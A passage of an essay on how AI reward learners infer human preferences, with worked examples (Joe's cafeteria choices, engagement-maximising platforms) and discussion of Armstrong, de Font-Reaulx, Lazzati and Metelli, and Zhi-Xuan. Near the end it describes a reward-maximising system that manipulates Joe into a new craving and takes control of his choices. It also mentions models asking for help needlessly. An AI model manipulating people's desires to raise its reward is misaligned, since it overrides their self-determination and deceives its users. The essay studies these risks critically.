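Online platforms often face this problem on a large scale, because they measure what people want by how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this measure can mislead even a platform that only wants to make its users happy. In their model, a user has an impulsive System 1 and a far-sighted System 2. After each post or video, System 1 moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to stay.

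System 2 gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability q that it continues. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. If she visits at all, the expected number of items she views is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see. The second covers those that System 1 goes on viewing after System 2 has had enough. If System 2 expects the benefit to be negative, she stays away. With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.8, a platform that makes its content harder and harder to put down gets these results:

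| p | Items per visit | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, because she quits | 0 |

Her visits get longer until she suddenly leaves for good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the content that keeps her longest always gives her no net benefit. But visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, she again views ten items, and her net benefit is 10. The platform can't tell these cases apart by the length of her visits.

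Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's real preferences are those of System 2. Critics accuse Thaler and Sunstein of a similar assumption, that people have an inner rational agent. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption is fairly plausible for someone who deletes an app in disgust, but less clearly so for someone who likes to unwind in the evening and feels guilty about it the next day.

### Can users steer the system?

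A user who knows that the platform learns from her could try to teach it by refusing tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she must plan for this to be worthwhile. For example, a user might want calm music while she works but also be a fan of a distracting singer. She decides whether to start listening, but her impulsive System 1 determines how long she continues. The platform earns more from the singer, because people listen for longer, and it has evidence that many other users do want the singer.

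Say that calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. Refusing the singer costs her 8 now, and in return she gains 2 on each later recommendation. In Shirali's model, when the other users' tastes are strong enough to determine what the platform offers by default, she refuses only if her planning horizon is longer than

10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look ten recommendations ahead. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the singer every time, and the platform keeps recommending what suits its own interests.

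A button for signalling lack of interest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1 unit. She can then press it and still listen to the singer some of the time, and the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. Her task is easier in the model than in reality, because the model assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the platform correctly accounts for her strategy.

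A platform that understood users' mistakes perfectly might not use the knowledge to help them. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Paul Heidhues, Mats Köster and Botond Kőszegi, 2023) models online intermediaries that direct shoppers towards products they are likely to buy. According to the summary on Kőszegi's home page, steering based on good information about consumers' mistakes is "typically harmful, sometimes extremely so", and the three economists argue that much real steering is of this kind. In an earlier example from Heidhues and Kőszegi, firms lend some borrowers more than is good for society because those borrowers will end up paying interest they didn't expect. A reward learner that separates people's goals from their errors produces the information such a firm would want.

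### A folk psychology learned from text

Evans and colleagues wrote their theory of human error by hand, but a language model may already have learned one from its training text, which is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. Ellis and Huang's experiment is a limited test of this, since Claude had to infer from a few choices what each participant wanted.

Claude did better than chance even with no information about a participant, so its predictions must have relied on some prior expectations. Ellis and Huang also had Claude read each participant's 13 choices and write the instructions in her place. An AI that followed these instructions correctly predicted 73 per cent of her new choices, about as many as an AI that saw the 13 choices directly. Claude could therefore describe a person's apparent motives, and on average its descriptions were more useful than her own.

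Claude's explanations don't sound much like ordinary folk psychology, though. Its instructions used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often as the participants' instructions did, while participants were five times as likely to use words such as "highest" and "chance". When Claude worked from past choices, 80 per cent of its predictions matched those of a standard economic model of risk, which did about equally well overall. Claude may have been applying economics learned from textbooks. The lotteries also gave it little opportunity to show it could recognise a false belief, because participants could see all the prizes and probabilities. Evans and colleagues' human judges readily suggested that Beth didn't know the noodle shop was closed, but Ellis and Huang's results don't show whether a language model would likewise attribute a false belief to someone who keeps Elfie away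 from the cliff.

A model's learned theory of people includes normative assumptions that nobody wrote down. Ellis and Huang studied cases where a participant's instructions pointed to one lottery and her past choices to the other. Given both, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think this may reflect how the two companies train their models, since Anthropic's method puts more weight on what users say they want. If so, a participant whose words and choices conflict could get different lotteries depending on whose model she used, and neither model would have learned from her whether to follow her words or her choices.

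A model could also learn the prejudices of the people whose explanations it learns from. If the accounts it has learned from mostly attribute patients' refusal of painkillers to ignorance, it may misjudge the monk with the broken leg just as his doctor did.

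## Which principles rule out the wrong reward functions?

Every reward learner relies on assumptions about people, whether its programmers write them down or it learns them from text. Charity principles and welfare criteria could supply some of these assumptions. In the example of Joe's lunches, no single principle is enough to identify what he wants, but two together are. However, a machine that acts on the answer faces problems that philosophers and economists mostly don't.

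### The principles in the cafeteria

Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first in the display, and never the stale sandwich. His choices fit someone who loves fruit or cake but is distracted by the display, or someone who loves sandwiches but always takes what he likes least. They also fit three degenerate accounts, in which he wants nothing and follows a routine, wants exactly what he takes, or wants exactly what he leaves. The table, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows which accounts remain under each principle and what a helper could then serve him.

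| Principle | Accounts that remain | What a helper could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal rationality | wants what he takes; wants nothing | whatever he would take, or anything |
| Simplicity | the three degenerate accounts | anything |
| Humanity | fruit lover; cake lover | fruit or cake |
| Unambiguous choice | fruit lover; cake lover | fruit or cake |
| Trust in his remark about sugar | fruit lover; a sandwich lover who likes cake least | fruit or the sandwich |
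| Humanity and trust in his remark | fruit lover | fruit |

An interpreter who makes Joe as rational as possible can reject the account in which he wants sandwiches, because he would then be failing at every meal. But she must also reject the accounts in which he wants fruit or wants cake, because in each he sometimes takes the wrong food. Two degenerate accounts remain. In one, Joe wants whatever he takes, which between cake and fruit means whichever is displayed first. In the other, he wants nothing and so can't go wrong. Ranking the accounts by simplicity doesn't help, because the degenerate ones come at or near the top, and well ahead of the sensible ones if Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right.

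Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter asks what someone in Joe's position would want. Hardly anyone wants a food because it is at the front, or prefers stale bread to fresh fruit, but many customers want cake and many want fruit, so the principle leaves cake and fruit tied. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also leaves them tied. An economist who uses it treats the order of the food as a frame, so he never considers a taste for whatever is at the front, and Joe's choices place only the sandwich below the other foods.

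The helper can use Joe's remark that he wants to eat less sugar to choose between the tied reward functions, but this requires two normative assumptions, that Joe is much like other customers and that he means what he says. The remark isn't enough by itself, because a sandwich lover who likes cake least could honestly say the same thing.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every method of correcting preferences brings in judgements like these from outside, such as which features of a choice are mere framing or what a fully informed person would know.

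### Armstrong's normative assumptions

Armstrong then looked for suitable assumptions in a series of essays, starting from the fact that people often agree about who is being irrational. For example, almost everyone regards *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, as a bias. Armstrong had never heard anyone argue that people really value goods at prices close to random numbers. A programmer might be able to identify the assumption behind this shared judgment and use it.

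One candidate principle is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. This alone doesn't show which gift she wants, because she may like saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that her expressed regret is accurate, she wants the sword. But she could still be anti-rational, for example if she wants to lie about her gift and fails every time.

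Now suppose she can influence which gift she receives, and she tries to get the sword. An interpreter could still claim that she is good at getting gifts and hopeless at lying. But that requires a more complicated planner than one that is good at both, so simplicity now supports the sensible account, especially if variations on the experiment give the same result. This argument from simplicity depends on the assumption about regret.

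The assumption has exceptions. For example, in front of a beloved but formal relative, people praise presents they dislike. Armstrong concedes that a full list of exceptions might be so complicated that simplicity would stop helping. He also warns that a machine relying on regret alone might just minimise regret, for instance by hiding from people what they had missed. One reader pointed out that some people may regret every choice they make, in which case their regret would be no evidence of their preferences.

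A second essay with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, considers trusting everything people say. People lie and have biases, which programmers could train a system to spot using a database of labelled lies. But the labels would also be statements made by people with faults of their own. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. Joe might not mention sugar if the director first asked him about life's small pleasures.

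Armstrong's more promising idea is that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what doesn't matter. He prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry at lunch, and nobody thinks this irrational, because the time of day affects his appetite. He then imagines people offering different prices for the same product. He would call the difference a bias if they had heard different random numbers in a quiet classroom, and perfectly rational if the seller had insulted some of them and complimented others in a broadcast to the whole world. If the seller had done so without the broadcast, the difference would fall somewhere in between. Similarly, if the cook stood behind the first dish and looked hurt whenever someone reached past it, few people would call Joe's habit a mistake.

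He therefore suggests that programmers first train a system to recognise the emotions and personal narratives that people consider important. The system would then use these categories to interpret what people say and to ask its own questions. He admits that the proposal is vague and that different cultures would fill in the details differently.

Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions need not be complex* that these assumptions can be simpler than human values, because a short rule can pick out a very long reward function. For instance, a rule could search a program's code for one part that scores outcomes and another that chooses actions by those scores, and then return the first part, however long it is. This rule would find nothing in a human brain, but Armstrong hopes that a more complicated one, which uses what we know about people, would find a reward function there.

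### Learned or defined?

Another of Armstrong's essays, *Learning values, or defining them?*, compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. There either is a teapot or there isn't, even though nobody has searched for one. In the match, Diego Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, the referee allowed it, and Argentina went through. Whether Argentina properly won depends on whether winning means having the official result or having it within the rules, and no further facts about the match would settle that.

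Armstrong thinks questions about human values are usually like the one about the match. If he's right, a procedure for turning people's behaviour and statements into a reward function partly defines what their values are. Its designers should ask whether they would accept it as a definition, including in strange cases, instead of assuming that refining it will bring it closer to the truth. He adds that even someone who believes in a true reward function has no satisfactory definition of it, and so can't easily tell whether a procedure is converging on it.

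This is good advice about cake and fruit if Joe has never settled which he prefers, but it seems too sweeping as a general view. A patient who refuses medicine because she thinks it is poison wants to avoid being poisoned, and inferring that she wants to stay ill gets a fact about her wrong. It would also be odd to say that calling Joe a sandwich lover is wrong only because it defines his values poorly.

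### Inferring values from other values

Most things people care about never show in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never had to show. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one. He can infer this because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy and a scorpion would threaten that.

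He proposes that machines should make such inferences too, working out some of a person's values from others as well as from her behaviour. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o might affect. For each of these,

Impact(o, x) = [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)],

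with probabilities that reflect what she believes. Suppose avoiding diabetes is worth 200 units to Joe, and he thinks that eating cake every day instead of fruit would raise his risk from 5 to 8 per cent. The impact of the cake is then 0.03 × −200, or −6. If he enjoys cake 4 units more than fruit, he wants the fruit overall.

De Font-Reaulx's formula also separates what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. A program that observes Miriam getting a flu vaccination may infer that she finds vaccinations rewarding, and a helper acting on this would keep booking them after she was immune. Under the formula, a vaccination has no impact once she is immune, so the helper would stop.

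An interpreter who applies the principle of humanity has to imagine what she would want in someone else's position, which is hard when nobody has ever been in that position. De Font-Reaulx gives her a way to calculate the answer. A machine could work out that people would object to an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy much else that they value. The method matters more as machines become able to bring about a wider range of outcomes.

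The method is less helpful with Joe, because it still needs r. He wants the cake if he enjoys it 8 units more than fruit, rather than 4, but his choices at the counter don't show which figure is right. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless. Edelman and colleagues also want AI systems to represent why people value things, for example that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. They acknowledge that such work is still mostly theoretical.

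### Where the precedents may not carry over

Davidson thought the principle of charity was part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. If he was right, an interpretation that makes someone out to be mostly wrong can't be correct. But this is a claim about a person's attitudes as a whole, and the safety of a helper often depends on just one of them. Suppose an interpreter is right about nearly everything Joe thinks, but believes he avoids nuts because he dislikes the taste, when he is actually allergic to them. By Davidson's standards the interpreter understands Joe very well, but a machine with the same understanding might kill him by giving him food that contains nuts.

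Welfare economists usually compare a few policies. The cafeteria director chooses between two arrangements of ordinary food, so she can't do Joe much harm even if she misjudges him. An optimiser searches through a huge number of options for the one with the highest estimated reward, and that option is often one it has overestimated. Suppose all the options are equally good, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, it overestimates its choice by about 0.6 if it picks the highest-rated of two options, and by almost 5 if it picks the highest-rated of a million.

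Simple statements of what someone wants also become dangerous when a machine takes them to extremes. Joe's remark about sugar is a sensible reason to offer him fruit instead of cake. A helper that treated "less sugar" as his whole reward function would give him the stale sandwich, because it contains less sugar than the fruit or the cake.

A capable system can also change the frames that produce its evidence. If a helper always puts the fruit first, Joe always takes fruit, and his recorded choices no longer conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion then ranks fruit above cake, unless someone knows what he would do if the order were reversed. A company that makes more money from cake could get the opposite ranking by always putting the cake first.

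Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme version in an appendix. Advertising systems can already show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that they really like the product. A system that maximises expected reward may do this even if it doubts that the new desire is genuine. Suppose it expects 10 units of reward if it leaves Joe's tastes alone. It could instead make him crave bread rolls, which are so cheap that satisfying the craving would earn 2,000 units if the craving counted as something he really wants. By his original tastes, the result would be worth 5. If the system gives the craving a 1 per cent chance of counting, its expected reward is

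0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 24.95,

so it creates the craving. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability.

Even a system that was certain what Joe wanted could gain by taking control of his choices, because he sometimes makes mistakes. The obvious objection is that Joe wants to run his own life. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this matters but admit their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination.

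### What to do when the ranking has gaps

Suppose a helper has narrowed the possibilities for Joe to the fruit lover and the cake lover. Each values his favourite of the two foods at 1, the other food at 0.6 and the sandwich at 0. Serving fruit loses nothing if Joe is the fruit lover and 0.4 if he is the cake lover, and these losses are reversed if the helper serves cake. Serving the sandwich loses 1 in either case, so the helper can rule it out without knowing which one Joe is.

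Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise this approach. They observe that most reward learners pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the reward functions that fit the feedback and act as if it were the true one. Their method keeps all the reward functions that fit and chooses the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. For Joe, this could mean half a portion of each food. If half a portion is half as good, the loss is 0.2 for either Joe. The remaining loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If the kitchen had run out of fruit, the loss would be zero, since both Joes prefer cake to the sandwich.

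Lazzati and Metelli also find that the most robust estimate of a reward function may not itself fit the observed behaviour. Averaging the rewards of the two Joes gives 0.8 for fruit, 0.8 for cake and 0 for the sandwich, which describes someone who doesn't mind whether he gets fruit or cake. A helper can reasonably use these numbers to hedge, but it shouldn't report them as what Joe wants.

This kind of caution depends on which accounts of Joe the helper considers. If it again includes the one in which he loves sandwiches, it can no longer rule out any of the three foods. If it considers too few accounts, it may leave out the true one. The helper may also choose half portions when a whole one would have delighted him. When the worst case is still too bad, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

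Asking people is the obvious way to get more feedback, but it takes their time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can act on its own diagnosis or ask someone first. The person gives a correct answer 80 per cent of the time, an uninformative one 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average loss is 11 − 10p from acting and 6 − 1.5p from asking, so the robot should ask if p is below about 0.59. The loss from asking includes 3 units for the question itself. If the question added 6 units instead, the robot should ask only if p were below 0.24, and if it added 10, the robot should never ask.

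The same reasoning applies at lunch. A helper that thinks the two Joes equally likely loses 0.2 on average by serving either food, so it should ask only if the question bothers Joe by less than that. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that follows this rule, asking only when the expected benefit of an answer, minus the burden of asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. Ordinary language models don't yet weigh this well. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models asked for help between 20 and 96 per cent of the time, even though the penalty for waiting was so large that a model trying to maximise its score would never have asked. A question can also create the preference it was meant to discover, so Joe's answer may depend on which food the helper names first.

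The helper could instead leave the choice to Joe. This respects his wish to decide for himself and is probably best when the options really are hard to compare. But Joe takes whatever is in front, so the director who arranges the counter still determines what he eats. The director could make this less arbitrary by randomizing the order or by having Joe name every dish before he chooses. Choosing also takes time and effort.

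### Who gets to correct the feedback?

A developer who knows that people make mistakes may want to correct their feedback before a machine learns from it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the "true" values these corrections are meant to recover are real. They worry that correcting feedback could remove valuable information, and that someone could abuse the process to remove inconvenient views. They mention research in which people became indecisive when asked for moral judgements about allocating kidneys. A developer might treat the indecision as noise and average it away, although it may show that people see good reasons on both sides.

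A developer could abuse corrections for bias. Suppose raters keep marking down answers that promote the developer's own products. The developer could call this an irrational bias against advertising and subtract it, using the same mathematics that another developer uses to remove a real bias. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for setting aside suspect choices offers some protection, because it requires evidence of a misunderstanding. Under that rule, the developer could correct the ratings if it had evidence that raters had misread the answers, but not merely because it disliked the ratings. Publishing the uncorrected feedback and the reasons for each change would also make abuse easier to detect.

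### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers should stop treating people's preferences as the target. Preferences are often incomplete, change over time, and adapt to whatever is available, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A machine that tries to satisfy them needs some other basis for deciding which ones count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each system follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They accept that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one advantage against another.

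Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much of current practice already resembles their proposal. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what the raters want for themselves. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't assume they know what the user values. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the user make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. The assistant lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help the user harm others.

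Norms like these can settle matters that Joe's preferences leave open, without requiring a theory of what he wants most deeply. An app that takes cafeteria orders should probably list both foods fairly and let him choose. A dietitian can put the fruit first if he hired her to help him cut down on sugar.

The proposal still requires inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has to learn the preferences of the person it is helping. Developers also have to learn the norms, usually from people's judgements of what a good assistant would do, and those judgements can be mistaken too. If raters consistently prefer assistants that flatter them, a developer has to decide whether flattery is part of the raters' ideal of a good assistant or whether their liking for it is a weakness that the ideal assistant wouldn't exploit.
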